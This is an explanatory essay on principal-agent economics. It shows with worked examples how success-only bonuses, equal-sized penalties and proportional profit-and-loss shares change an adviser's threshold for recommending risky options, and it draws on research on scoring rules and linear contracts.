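# Success-only bonuses and the incentive to recommend risky choices

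## What is a success-only bonus, and how does it change a recommendation?

A success-only bonus is a payment that an adviser receives if a risk she recommended succeeds, with no deduction if it fails. Roughly similar pay arrangements exist in lending, fund management, merger advice and company boardrooms. They are attractive because the client pays only when things go well. But the adviser shares in the gains from a risk while someone else bears the losses, so she may recommend risks that this person would refuse if he knew what she knows. How far her advice shifts depends on a few numbers and can be worked out with simple algebra.

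Economists study this as a principal-agent problem. A principal (a client, an employer, a board of directors) relies on an agent who has different interests, and cannot see everything the agent does or knows. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) finds the same structure between employees and managers, lawyers and clients, doctors and patients, and chief executives and boards.

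The danger in these relationships is called moral hazard. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, explains that an agent whose actions the principal cannot observe may benefit himself while shrinking the total they have to divide. The standard example is insurance. A driver with full cover has less reason to be careful, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) points out, and an insurer who could see every careless act would pay only for true accidents.

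Many early models dealt with hidden effort. An adviser's judgement is also hidden, since she knows better than the principal how likely the risk is to pay off. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, combined the two. In his model, an executive works to find out how profitable various projects are and then picks one. Lambert showed that the executive and the principal will not always agree on which project is best. Depending on the conditions, the principal ends up with too much or too little investment in risky projects.

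### The adviser's threshold

An adviser must recommend either a risky option or a safe one to a principal. The risky option succeeds with probability p, which only she knows. The principal gains an amount G if it succeeds and loses an amount L if it fails, while the safe option leaves him at zero. *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) uses these elements to study advisers who worry about their reputations. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume for now that the adviser cares only about her expected pay, that she cannot change p or the stakes, and that the principal follows her advice.

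On average the risk is worth pG − (1 − p)L to the principal. That is positive when p is above

L / (G + L)

which is the efficient threshold. If the gain and the loss are the same size, the risk is worth taking at anything better than even odds. If the loss is three times the gain, it takes three successes to pay for one failure, and the threshold is 75%.

If the principal could observe p, he would need no special contract and could take the risk whenever p exceeded the threshold. He can't rely on asking the adviser for p, because an adviser who profits when the risk goes ahead has a reason to overstate p. So the principal has to base pay on what he can observe, which is the recommendation and, if the risk goes ahead, the result. After safe advice, nobody finds out whether the risky option would have worked.

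In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested different pay schemes on bank loan officers in India. They describe each contract by three numbers, which are what an officer receives when a loan she approved performs, when it defaults, and when she declines the application. An adviser's pay can be written the same way, as (success pay, failure pay, safe pay).

If she recommends the risky option, she expects to earn

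p × success pay + (1 − p) × failure pay

and if she recommends the safe option she earns the safe pay for certain. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives her recommendation threshold:

(safe pay − failure pay) / (success pay − failure pay)

This holds for any scheme that pays more for success than for failure. The numerator is what she gives up if she recommends the risky option and it fails, and the denominator is the difference between her payoffs from success and failure. She recommends the risky option if its chance of success is above the threshold, and the safe option if it is below.

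Adding a salary of 50 to all three numbers does not change the threshold, because the salary cancels out in both subtractions. Doubling all three numbers does not change it either. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, derive a threshold of the same kind and note that it does not depend on the distribution of the adviser's information. How often she comes across a good risk affects how often she recommends one, but not how confident she must be to do so. In their model, the principal also sometimes vetoes risky advice. The chance of a veto does not affect the threshold, because a veto leaves the adviser in the same position as safe advice would have.

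### A worked example

Suppose success brings the principal 100 and failure costs him 300. The efficient threshold is then 300/400, or 75%. Suppose also that the probability of success, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 across the adviser's cases.

With ideal advice, the principal takes the risk only when p is above 75%, which happens in a quarter of cases. The average p in those cases is 87.5%, so taking the risk gains him 87.5 − 37.5 = 50 on average, or 12.5 per case across all cases. Without an adviser, he would face an average p of 50%, at which the risk loses 100 on average, so he would always play safe and gain nothing. The adviser's knowledge is therefore worth at most 12.5 per case.

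A success-only bonus of 10, written (10, 0, 0), pays her 10 if she recommends a prospect that succeeds and nothing otherwise. Her threshold is now 0/10, or zero. She expects to earn 0.5 by recommending a prospect with a 5% chance of success, compared with nothing if she advises against it. The principal expects to lose 280 on that prospect, but she bears none of the loss. She therefore recommends it and every other prospect, and the principal's average result is 50 − 150 = −100 per case. The good quarter of cases still adds 12.5 to that average, but the other three quarters subtract 112.5.

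A natural repair is to charge her as much for failure as she earns for success. This equal-sized scheme, (10, −10, 0), gives a threshold of 10/20, or 50%, so she now turns down the worse half of the prospects. Those she recommends have an average success rate of 75%, which is exactly the principal's break-even point, so he gains nothing on average. The prospects between 50% and 75% lose him 12.5, which cancels his gain on those above 75%.

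A proportional scheme gives her a fixed share of the principal's gain or loss. A tenth share gives her payoffs of (10, −30, 0), so her threshold is 30/40, or 75%. She recommends the same risks he would choose himself, and he gets the full 12.5.

| Scheme | Pay (success, failure, safe) | Recommendation threshold | Share of cases where she recommends the risk | Principal's result per case, before her pay | Her expected pay per case |
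|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only | (10, 0, 0) | 0% | 100% | −100 | 5 |
| Equal-sized | (10, −10, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Proportional | (10, −30, 0) | 75% | 25% | +12.5 | 1.25 |

The last column shows that the adviser earns most under the scheme that hurts the principal most, so she would choose the success-only bonus if she could pick among these three contracts.

The figure of −100 applies only if the principal keeps following advice that never changes. If he understood the bonus, he would realize that he can learn nothing from a recommendation she makes in every case, so he would ignore her, play safe and get zero. He would then lose only the 12.5 that good advice would have been worth. The larger loss falls on clients who don't know how their adviser is paid, or who know and trust her anyway.

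### Why failure has to count, and by how much

The size of the success-only bonus does not affect the result. Cutting it from 10 to 1 or raising it to 1,000 leaves the threshold at zero, because the safe pay and the failure pay are still the same. A principal who trims the bonus to discourage reckless advice therefore changes only his wage bill. The adviser's attitude to risk makes no difference either, because under (10, 0, 0) her worst result from recommending the risk is the same as her certain result from advising against it.

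The equal-sized scheme fails because its threshold is always 50%, which is efficient only when G equals L. The adviser recommends too many risks when the loss is bigger than the gain, as in the example, and too few when the gain is bigger. If the two numbers are swapped, so that success brings 300 and failure costs 100, the efficient threshold falls to 25%. With ideal advice the principal now makes 112.5 per case, against the 100 he would make with no adviser by taking every risk. The equal-sized scheme also yields 100, since the adviser turns down every prospect between 25% and 50%. The success-only bonus yields 100 too, because she recommends everything and most of it is worth doing. Adding a penalty of the same size as the bonus therefore gains the principal nothing here, because he loses as much from too much caution as he did from too much risk.

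A lender, for example, can lose far more on a loan than it can gain, because it earns only interest if the loan is repaid but can lose most of the principal if the borrower defaults. The small-business loans in Cole and colleagues' experiment had no collateral and carried interest of 15 to 30 per cent a year, and the researchers assumed that the lender would recover only 10 per cent on a default. A loan officer whose reward for a repaid loan equalled the penalty for a default would approve too many such loans.

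With p spread evenly, there is a formula for what a wrong threshold costs the principal per case, compared with ideal advice:

½ × (G + L) × (her threshold − efficient threshold)²

In the original example, the principal loses 112.5 (200 × 0.75²) with a threshold of zero, 12.5 (200 × 0.25²) with a threshold of 50%, and only 0.5 with a threshold of 70%. Small mistakes lose him little because the cases just on the wrong side of the line are nearly break-even. Lukyanov and colleagues make the same point for a general distribution of p. The principal therefore doesn't need to get the penalty exactly right, but he does need to avoid a large error, and zero is about as wrong as a penalty can be when L is large compared with G.

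The proportional scheme gives the right threshold for any stakes and any share. If she receives a fraction α of the gain and bears the same fraction of the loss, her threshold is αL / (αG + αL), and the α cancels, leaving L / (G + L). Lukyanov and colleagues call this "proportional alignment", meaning that her expected stake in the risk is positive exactly when the principal's is. The idea dates back to the beginnings of the field. Holmström recounts that Robert Wilson in 1969 and Stephen Ross in 1973 asked when two people who share a risk will rank gambles identically, and that the answer involved preferences for which straight-line sharing is the best way to divide the risk.

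Loss aversion does affect the proportional scheme. An adviser who feels losses twice as strongly as equal gains treats (10, −30, 0) as (10, −60, 0), so she recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least 60/70, or about 86%. She is then somewhat too cautious, which by the formula above costs the principal a little over 2 per case, so the scheme is still by far the best of the three.

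### When failure costs the adviser something anyway

Few advisers walk away from a failure with no cost at all. A bad recommendation can mean weeks of explaining, a lost client, or a poorer opinion of her among people who might hire her next. Call the money value of all this f. Her true payoffs under a success-only bonus of b are then (b, −f, 0), and the threshold formula gives

f / (b + f)

Lukyanov and Vlasova derive a slightly longer expression because they also include the adviser's gain in reputation from a success. Without that gain, their expression reduces to this one.

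So a private cost of failure restores a threshold even though the contract contains no penalty. With a bonus of 10, a private cost of 1 gives a threshold of 9%, a cost of 10 gives 50%, and a cost of 30 gives 75%, which is the efficient level in the example. In general, the threshold is efficient when the ratio of the private cost f to the bonus equals the ratio of L to G.

The size of the bonus, which had no effect before, now has a large one. If f is 30, the adviser requires a 94% chance of success when the bonus is 2, 75% when it is 10, and 25% when it is 90. The principal can therefore make her more or less cautious by changing the bonus, but he has to know f to choose the right amount. Two advisers with the same bonus of 10 and private costs of 10 and 60 will use thresholds of 50% and 86%. From outside, one may look bold and the other careful, when they differ only in how much they stand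 to lose.

### Volume commissions and shares of profit and loss

A volume commission pays for each recommendation or deal whatever its outcome, unlike a success-only bonus, though people often confuse the two. In the three-number notation, a volume commission is (10, 10, 0). The threshold formula does not apply here, because success pay and failure pay are equal and its denominator is therefore zero. The adviser earns 10 for recommending the risk and nothing for advising against it, so recommending it pays more at any p. Cole and colleagues likewise predict that loan officers who care only about money, and earn it by approving loans, will approve every application and put no effort into screening.

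In the basic model, a volume commission and a success-only bonus lead to the same bad advice. Their incentives differ when the adviser can recommend only one of two risky options. She picks the option more likely to succeed under the success-only bonus, but has no reason to prefer either under the volume commission.

A private loss from failure also affects the adviser differently under a volume commission than under a success-only bonus. A volume commission of b with a private loss of f has payoffs (b, b − f, 0), so her threshold is 1 − b/f if f is bigger than b, and zero otherwise. If b and f are both 10, she recommends everything under the volume commission but has a threshold of 50% under the success-only bonus. The commission is paid even when the choice fails, so it takes a much larger loss to deter her. Holmström warns about strong incentives within firms, citing the American bank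 Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

Some bonuses fall between the two because the principal measures success imperfectly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, look at firms where engineers propose a new product feature, test it on live users and launch it if the test shows a statistically significant improvement. If an engineer earns a bonus for each launch, whatever the feature's long-run value, the bonus resembles a success-only bonus because the feature must pass a test. But it also pays out on some failures, because test results are noisy. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a feature with no effect passes about one time in forty. An engineer may therefore find it worthwhile to test weak ideas in the hope of a lucky result.

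The phrase "profit share" can also refer to two different contracts. One gives the adviser a tenth of the gains and no share of the losses, which is a success-only bonus expressed as a percentage, (10, 0, 0). The other adds a charge of a tenth of the losses, which makes it the proportional scheme, (10, −30, 0). Both pay the adviser the same amount on every success, so a client who has seen only successes cannot tell from past bills which contract they have.

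In its extreme form, profit and loss sharing hands the whole venture to the adviser. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this a franchise contract, in which the agent pays the principal a fixed fee and takes all the profits and losses that follow. With a fee of 5, the payoffs in the example become (95, −305, −5). The threshold is again the efficient 300/400, and a risk-neutral agent with enough money will make all the right choices.

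Limited liability means that an adviser's pay cannot fall below some floor, usually zero, either because the law forbids lower pay or because she doesn't have the money to pay a penalty. Loan officers, for example, decide on sums far larger than any penalty a bank could enforce against them, as Cole and colleagues explain.

Capping the adviser's losses can turn a proportional scheme into a success-only bonus. If she receives a tenth of any gain and pays a tenth of any loss, but never pays more than r, then for r up to 30 her pay is (10, −r, 0) and her threshold is r / (10 + r). A cap of 30 gives a threshold of 75%. A cap of 10 gives the equal-sized scheme, with a threshold of 50%, and a cap of zero gives the success-only bonus. Many success-only bonuses probably arise because a principal offers a share in the results and the adviser can't pay her part of a loss.

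If the cap on the adviser's losses is above zero, the principal can keep her losses within it by offering a smaller share. With a cap of 10, a thirtieth share gives (3.33, −10, 0) and brings the threshold back to 75%. This works because the adviser in the example does nothing costly. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the engineer bears part of the cost of each test, so his share has to be large enough to cover that cost. The cap can then shield him from enough of the losses to make a harmful test worth running. If the cap is zero, even the smallest share fails, because the adviser can't bear any of a loss. Her threshold will then rise above zero only if safe advice earns her something or if failure hurts her in some way outside the contract.

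## Which payments lead an adviser to recommend what the principal would choose?

The proportional scheme, which pays the adviser a positive share of the principal's gain or loss, gives her the same threshold as the principal, with or without a fixed salary. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average pay, and has no other stake in the decision, this is the only kind of scheme that leads her to choose as he would whatever she believes about the risk.

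### The proof with three payments

Call her success pay s, her failure pay f and her safe pay a. To choose as the principal would, she has to switch from the safe option to the risky one as p rises past the efficient threshold. That requires s to be larger than f, since otherwise a better chance of success would never make the risk more attractive to her. It also requires

(a − f) / (s − f) = L / (G + L)

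Write β for (s − f) / (G + L), which is positive. The equation then gives a − f = βL, so the failure pay is a − βL. The success pay is higher than that by β(G + L), which makes it a + βG. Her three payments are therefore

(a + βG, a − βL, a)

or a fixed amount a plus a share β of whatever the principal gains or loses.

With only two possible results, the principal can pick any a and any positive β. He only has to make the adviser's loss from a failure L/G times her gain from a success, both measured against what she gets for safe advice. In the running example, the loss must be three times the gain.

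### More than two outcomes

Most ventures can end in more than two ways. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer prove a general version of the result. Their adviser recommends one of several actions and predicts what will happen if the principal takes it. The principal follows the recommendation, sees the outcome, and pays her based on the prediction and the outcome. He can't base her pay on what other actions would have led to, because he never sees that, and he doesn't know what she believes. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules make it best for her to be honest, whatever her beliefs are.

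For an adviser to recommend what the principal would choose, her pay for any given prediction must be a straight-line function of his utility, and the line must not slope downwards. Roughly, this is because actions worth the same to him on average must bring her the same expected pay. If she expected to earn more from one of two such actions, she would still prefer it when it was slightly worse for him, and would then recommend the wrong one.

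A certain gain of 20 has the same average as a coin toss between 0 and 40, so the adviser's pay for a result of 20 must be exactly halfway between her pay for 0 and her pay for 40. The same holds for every other gamble, so her pay plotted against the result must be a straight line. Her share must also be positive. If the line sloped downwards, she would look for the worst action available, and if it were flat, she would have no reason to lie but also no reason to recommend the best action.

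The size of the adviser's share can depend on her prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the principal as selling her shares in his project at a rising price, so that she keeps buying until the next share costs more than she thinks it is worth. Suppose she starts with a 1% share and buys another 0.1% for each unit of gain she predicts. For these extra shares, she pays a total of her prediction squared, divided by 2,000. If a risk is worth 50 on average and she says so, she gets an extra 5%, which is worth 2.5 and costs 1.25. If she predicts 80, she gets an extra 8%, which is worth 4 and costs 3.2, so her profit on the extra shares falls from 1.25 to 0.8. Her profit is also 0.8 if she predicts 20.

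The principal can pay the adviser in this way to reveal only the average value of the action she recommends. If he also rewards her for getting the variance or the chance of a disaster right, he distorts her recommendation. This restriction does no harm in the running example, because the gamble yields either 100 or −300, so an average of 50 implies an 87.5% chance of success.

This result depends on the assumption that she has no other stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who care which decision the principal makes, and finds that they have a clear incentive to misreport. If a supplier secretly pays the adviser 5 whenever the risk goes ahead, the proportional scheme (10, −30, 0) becomes (15, −25, 0), and her threshold for recommending the risk drops from 75% to 62.5%. A principal who knows about the 5 can offset it by paying her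 5 for safe advice. If he doesn't know, he will wrongly believe that the contract leads her to recommend what he would choose.

### Why a reward for accuracy is not enough

A principal might instead try to pay for good forecasts. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defines as a rule under which nobody can expect a higher score by misreporting their beliefs. Chen and Kash, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call such rules powerful tools for events like elections and sports matches. A forecaster can't change who wins an election, so she can expect the best score by reporting what she believes.

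One version of the best-known rule, the Brier score, gives a forecaster 1 minus twice the square of the probability she assigned to the outcome that did not happen. If she says 90%, she scores 1 − 2 × 0.1² = 0.98 when the event occurs and 1 − 2 × 0.9² = −0.62 when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports it expects to score p² + (1 − p)², which is highest when p is close to 0 or 1.

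This causes trouble when her forecast decides what happens. Suppose an adviser can recommend a project with a 90% chance of success or one with a 2% chance, and the principal scores her forecast for whichever project he takes. She expects 0.82 from the good project and 0.96 from the bad one, because its failure is so easy to predict. So she recommends the bad one. If she has to forecast both, she can misreport the good project to make it look worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the general problem, in which the adviser steers the principal towards the option with the lower variance. It also cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem if the principal always takes the action that looks best. (The Brier score is symmetric, in that it treats success and failure alike.)

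According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), the rule breaks down because the advice changes which outcome anyone gets to observe. One remedy is for the principal to take every action with some probability and divide each score by that probability. A forecast that he tests one time in twenty then counts twenty times as much when tested. This restores the adviser's incentive to be honest and lets him learn about all the options, which a share in the project does not. But he has to take some bad risks on purpose. In the running example, taking all the risks below 75% would lose him 112.5 per case. Taking one in nine at random would lose him 12.5 per case, which equals the full value of her advice. Testing one in a hundred would lose him only about 1.1 per case, but he would have to multiply those scores by 100, which would make her pay vary enormously.

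### Aligning the adviser without charging her

Under the proportional scheme, the adviser must pay 30 when a risky choice fails. The principal can avoid this by raising the fixed amount a until the failure pay reaches zero. Adding 30 to every payment turns (10, −30, 0) into (40, 0, 30). Her threshold stays at 30/40, or 75%.

Failure still costs her the 30 she would have received for safe advice. A salary of 30 with a success-only bonus of 10 pays (40, 30, 30) and has a threshold of zero. The two contracts differ only in whether she keeps her salary after a failure.

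Payments of (40, 0, 30) cost the principal more than the advice is worth, which is 12.5 per case. The adviser recommends the risk in a quarter of cases, and it succeeds in 87.5% of those, so successes cost the principal 0.25 × 0.875 × 40 = 8.75 per case. Safe advice costs another 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, which brings the wage bill to 31.25. The principal can divide all three payments by ten, to (4, 0, 3), which keeps the same threshold and reduces the wage bill to 3.125.

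| Pay (success, failure, safe) | Share of gain or loss | Wage bill per case | Left for the principal | What she earns by always advising "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −30, 0) | 10% | 1.25 | 11.25 | 0 |
| (40, 0, 30) | 10% | 31.25 | −18.75 | 30 |
| (4, 0, 3) | 1% | 3.125 | 9.375 | 3 |

To give the adviser a share β without ever charging her, the principal must pay her a fixed amount of at least βL, where L is the possible loss. In the example, the cheapest such contract costs him 312.5β per case on average, so he gains only if the share is below 4%. A larger possible loss raises this cost, because the fixed amount must cover her share of the loss even if it is very unlikely.

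### What the principal has to know

For such a contract, the principal needs only the ratio of G to L, the outcome of any risk he takes, and a record of whether the adviser advised against the risks he didn't take. He doesn't need to know p, how often good risks come along, or how well informed she is.

A moderate mistake about the ratio costs the principal little. If he thinks failure costs 200 when it really costs 300, he will offer something like (3, 0, 2), which has a threshold of 67%. By the formula for the cost of a wrong threshold, he loses about 1.4 per case. When the stakes vary between projects, he does better to pay 3 plus 1% of the actual result than to fix the three payments in advance, because the payment then adjusts to each project. He only needs to be sure that no loss will exceed 300.

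The outcome may be hard to measure. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studies a principal who can't base pay on the true state of the world but can base it on a noisy signal, and works out what he can induce an adviser to learn and how to do so at the lowest cost. In the three-number case, noise does little harm if the principal knows the error rate, because he can adjust the pay to correct for it. If one failure in ten passes for a success, a failure under (4, 0, 3) earns the adviser 0.4 on average, and her threshold falls from 75% to 72%. Lowering the success pay to 3.87 restores it. But an adviser who can disguise her own failures has a strong incentive to hide the error rate from him.

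The principal also has to be able to distinguish advice to take the safe option from no advice. If the adviser brings him projects herself, she can collect 3 for each hopeless idea she raises and then rejects, so he has to control which cases she looks at.

### Paying people to say no

Even with a fixed list of cases, pay for safe advice attracts people who do no work. Under (4, 0, 3), someone who knows nothing about the projects can advise against every one and earn 3 per case. An adviser who knows p for every project earns 3.125. The extra 0.125 is her 1% share of the 12.5 that her knowledge is worth. The remaining 3, or 96% of her pay, is for something anyone could do. If finding out p cost her more than 0.125 per case, she wouldn't bother.

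Oesterheld and Conitzer note that rules which strictly reward honesty generally pay even experts whose information turns out to be worthless. The only way they see to avoid this is to base an expert's pay on how much her information was likely to be worth before she obtained it, which means judging the expert rather than the report.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) show in *Buying Opinions* that a principal can get the best possible result from a risk-neutral adviser if he can penalize her heavily enough, if information is cheap enough, or if he doesn't ask her to learn too much. He could, for example, charge her 3 per case for the right to advise, but that changes her payments from (4, 0, 3) to (1, −3, 0), so she again pays for failures out of her own pocket.

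A long run of rejections is suspicious, because an informed adviser would reject 20 projects in a row only about once in 300 times. But an idle adviser who knows that the principal watches for such runs can recommend one project in four at random. She still earns 2.75 per case, and the principal now loses 25 per case on the projects she picked blindly, whereas he lost only her wages when she rejected everything.

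The principal can do better if he finds out what happened to the projects he turned down. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, argue that this is often possible in venture capital and private equity, where a competitor may fund a company that the firm rejected, or the company may later go public. In their model, a junior employee investigates a deal at some cost to herself and recommends investing or passing. If the firm rewards only successful investments, she has a reason to recommend investing even after bad news, while rewarding only caution makes her too pessimistic. The cheapest solution is to pay her only for investments that do well and for passing on deals that do badly. Keppo and Li prove that the firm never needs more than three levels of pay, one of which is zero.

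The same idea roughly halves the wage bill in the running example. Suppose the adviser receives 1 for recommending a risk that succeeds, 3 for rejecting a risk that would have failed, and nothing otherwise. At a 75% chance of success, she expects 0.75 either way, so her threshold is right. The wage bill falls from 3.125 to 1.625 per case, and an idle adviser who rejects everything earns 1.5 instead of 3, still 0.125 less than the informed adviser. Carroll (2013), in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, explains why this works. The fixed amount can vary with the true state of the world without affecting her incentives, so the principal can drop it in states where she has no loss to share. Here he pays the 3 only when the project would have failed.

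Keppo and Li also compare their scheme with a plain share of the returns. In their example, the safe investment returns 1, and the risky one returns 0, 1 or 2, with good and bad projects equally common. The best plain share is one-twelfth. Under it, the employee makes the right recommendation 75% of the time, and the firm keeps 1.008 after her pay. Their own scheme pays her one-sixth when she recommends investing and the return is 2, or recommends passing and the return is 0. She then makes the right recommendation every time, and the firm keeps 1.1, which they describe as an improvement of about 9%. Compared with the 1 the firm could get from the safe investment without an adviser, it gains 0.1 under their scheme and 0.008 under the plain share.

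The best contract provably never brings in more than twice as much as the best plain share. The proof needs only a share of zero, which amounts to hiring nobody, so the bound gives little reason to choose a plain share.

All this depends on knowing how rejected projects would have turned out, and often nobody does. A company that drops a product before launch will never know how it would have sold. Keppo and Li show that in their model the firm can do without this information at negligible cost, but a principal who can't do without it has to pay the adviser the same for a rejection whether the project would have failed or succeeded.

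### How large should the share be?

A share of a half and a share of a trillionth align the adviser with the principal equally well. The size of the share starts to matter once the adviser has to spend time or money to become informed, because she weighs what she spends against only her share of the benefit.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), consider a principal who doesn't know what his adviser could find out or what it would cost her. They measure a contract by its regret, which is how much less the principal gets than he could if he knew everything she knows and controlled what she did. With one adviser, the only contract that minimizes worst-case regret gives her exactly half the profit.

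To see why, suppose the best available information is worth 12.5, as in the running example, and the adviser gets a share β. If the information costs her nothing, the principal gives away 12.5β unnecessarily. If it costs her slightly more than 12.5β, she doesn't look for it, and he misses out on almost 12.5(1 − β). Raising β increases his regret in the first case and reduces it in the second, and a share of one half limits it to 6.25 in both. To show that only a linear contract achieves this, Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that her expected pay must be the same for all prospects with the same average value, which again requires the contract to be linear. With n advisers, each gets 1/(n + 1), so two advisers would together take two-thirds of the profit.

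Half the profit is a lot to give away, and the principal can offer much less if he knows that the information is easy for the adviser to get. The result also doesn't account for limited liability. In the example, the adviser would owe 150 after each failure. The version that never charges her is (200, 0, 150), with a wage bill of about 156 per case. In some settings, she may also want to quit after discovering bad news because she expects a loss, but here she can recommend the safe option and get zero.

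*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) gives a different argument for sharing, using a model that includes limited liability from the start. The principal knows only some of the actions the agent can take to produce output, and he judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could leave him. In a simple example from Carroll's 2013 article, the principal knows that the agent can produce 90 on average at a cost to herself of 10. If he pays her a third of output, she can expect 30 − 10 = 20. She may have other options unknown to him, but she will choose one only if it gives her at least 20. He keeps two-thirds of output, which is at least twice what she gets after her costs, so he can count on at least 40.

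Other contracts also offer guarantees, but Carroll proves that none beats the best linear one. The principal knows only that an unforeseen action must pay the agent at least as much as the actions he knows about. To turn this into a minimum profit for himself, he needs his profit to rise at a fixed rate with her pay. If pay follows a curve, an unforeseen action might produce a mixture of outcomes that satisfies her but leaves him badly off. Carroll shows that the principal can replace the curve with a straight line that protects him at least as well. If output can be negative, the best contract pays a share of the amount by which the result exceeds the worst possible result. With a share of 10% and a worst result of −300, the payments are (40, 0, 30).

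The argument assumes that the principal doesn't know all the agent's options. If he did, he could often do better by paying only for the outcome that best indicates hard work. Advice also requires a modified contract. In the 2013 article, the expert names the best decision overall and the best one from a shorter list. The principal acts on the first, but pays her a share of what the second would have produced, plus an amount that depends on the true state. The shorter list saves him money because it lets him lower that amount without ever charging her. But he can calculate her pay only if the true state eventually becomes known.

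Even in Carroll's original setting, a single linear contract isn't always the principal's best option. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that he can sometimes get a better guarantee by drawing the contract at random before offering it. In one example, the best guarantee rises from 1.25 to 1.53, and in others the improvement can be arbitrarily large. The random draw protects him because no single unforeseen action is the worst case for every contract he might offer. Each contract in the draw is still linear, so the agent always receives a plain share of output.

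Carroll's guarantee also fails if the agent can benefit enough from a bad action in ways the contract doesn't cover. He allows for modest private benefits, but if the agent might steal all the output, for example, no contract can guarantee the principal anything.

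## Why would anyone pay only for success?

An adviser who is paid for recommending the safe option can collect her fee by rejecting every project without reading about it. A success-only bonus would pay her nothing for doing that. The principal also owes no bonus when a project has just lost him money, and the adviser has a reason to help a project succeed once it is under way. Whether these advantages outweigh the bad advice that the bonus encourages depends mostly on what kind of work the principal needs from her.

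### Two kinds of effort

An adviser can work to raise a project's chance of success, or she can work to find out what that chance is. A manager who fixes a product before its launch raises the chance. A loan officer who checks an applicant's accounts doesn't make him any more likely to repay, but she learns how likely he is to do so. (Cole and colleagues measured how much of this checking their loan officers did under different contracts.)

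A success-only bonus rewards work that raises the chance of success. Under (10, 0, 0), raising a recommended project's chance of success by ten percentage points adds 1 to the adviser's expected pay. But the bonus gives her no reason to investigate. In the running example, her investigation could be worth 12.5 to the principal, but she expects to earn 5 whether or not she investigates. If she doesn't, she knows only that the average chance of success is 50%, so she recommends the project. If she does, she recommends it whatever she finds, so her average chance of earning the bonus is still 50%.

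Under (10, −30, 0), an adviser who hasn't investigated recommends the safe option and earns nothing, because the risky one would cost her 10 on average. If she investigates and learns p, she recommends the risky option only in the quarter of cases where its expected payment is positive. Investigating is therefore worth an average of 1.25 per case to her. It is worth the same under (40, 0, 30), which adds 30 to each payment.

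| Pay (success, failure, safe) | She expects, without investigating | She expects, knowing p | Value of investigating to her | Value to her of ten more points on a recommended project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, −10, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (10, −30, 0) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4 |
| (40, 0, 30) | 30 | 31.25 | 1.25 | 4 |

The equal-sized scheme, (10, −10, 0), gives the adviser the strongest reason to investigate, even though the resulting advice leaves the principal no better off than playing safe. An adviser who knows nothing about the project is exactly undecided under this scheme, so information is especially useful to her, but she doesn't use it as the principal would. The principal wants an expert both to gather information and to use it as he would, and pay that is good for one purpose is often bad for the other. Demski and Sappington drew attention to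 this conflict in *Delegated Expertise* (1987).

### When the bonus is the cheapest contract

Suppose the principal has decided to go ahead with a project and needs someone to run it. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) study a risk-neutral agent whose pay can't fall below a floor. She chooses between high and low effort, which the principal can't observe, and high effort makes success more likely. They prove that the cheapest way to get high effort is to pay her the floor if the project fails and the floor plus a fixed bonus if it succeeds. The bonus equals the extra cost of high effort divided by the increase in the chance of success. If high effort costs her 2 more than low effort and raises the chance from 60% to 80%, the bonus is 2/0.2 = 10.

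She then expects to earn 8, or 6 after the cost of her effort. That is generous, but the principal can't reduce it without charging her for failures. Paying her for failures would raise his wage bill. If she received 5 after a failure, he would have to pay her 15 after a success to keep her working, so he would pay 5 more whatever happened.

The agent in this model also sees an early sign of how the project will turn out. Her pay depends on the outcome and not on what she reports, so she has no reason to hide bad news, though no reason to share it either. As long as the project still runs to the end, the principal can use her warning to protect himself, for example by licensing another technology as a fallback. If the licence costs 20 and brings in 100 when the project fails, he should buy it whenever she puts the chance of success below 80%.

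A bonus for success can also be a good way to pay a money manager, who does research and then chooses how much risk to take. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, assume that the manager and the investor are risk-neutral, that the manager's pay can't be negative and that the investor sees only the final return. One level of risk gives the highest average return. In the simplest version of the model, a manager who does no research can buy only a safe asset. Under fairly mild conditions, the investor can then do no better than to pay a fixed bonus if the return reaches a threshold, and nothing otherwise.

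Suppose the best portfolio returns 8% on average, the safe asset returns 3%, and each risky portfolio is as likely to do better than its average as worse. If the investor pays the manager a bonus only when the return reaches 8%, the best portfolio earns her the bonus half the time. Every other risky portfolio has a lower average, so it reaches 8% less than half the time, and the safe asset never does. If research costs her 1, a bonus of 2 paid half the time just covers it. She does the research and picks the best portfolio, and on average the investor pays only the cost of her work.

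In a more realistic case, a lazy manager can buy risky shares at random. If she reaches the threshold 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a diligent manager, the bonus has to rise to 1/(0.5 − 0.3) = 5. The diligent manager then earns an average bonus of 2.5 for work that costs her 1. Palomino and Prat show that, under a technical condition, a threshold bonus is still among the best contracts, but it generally leads to the wrong amount of risk.

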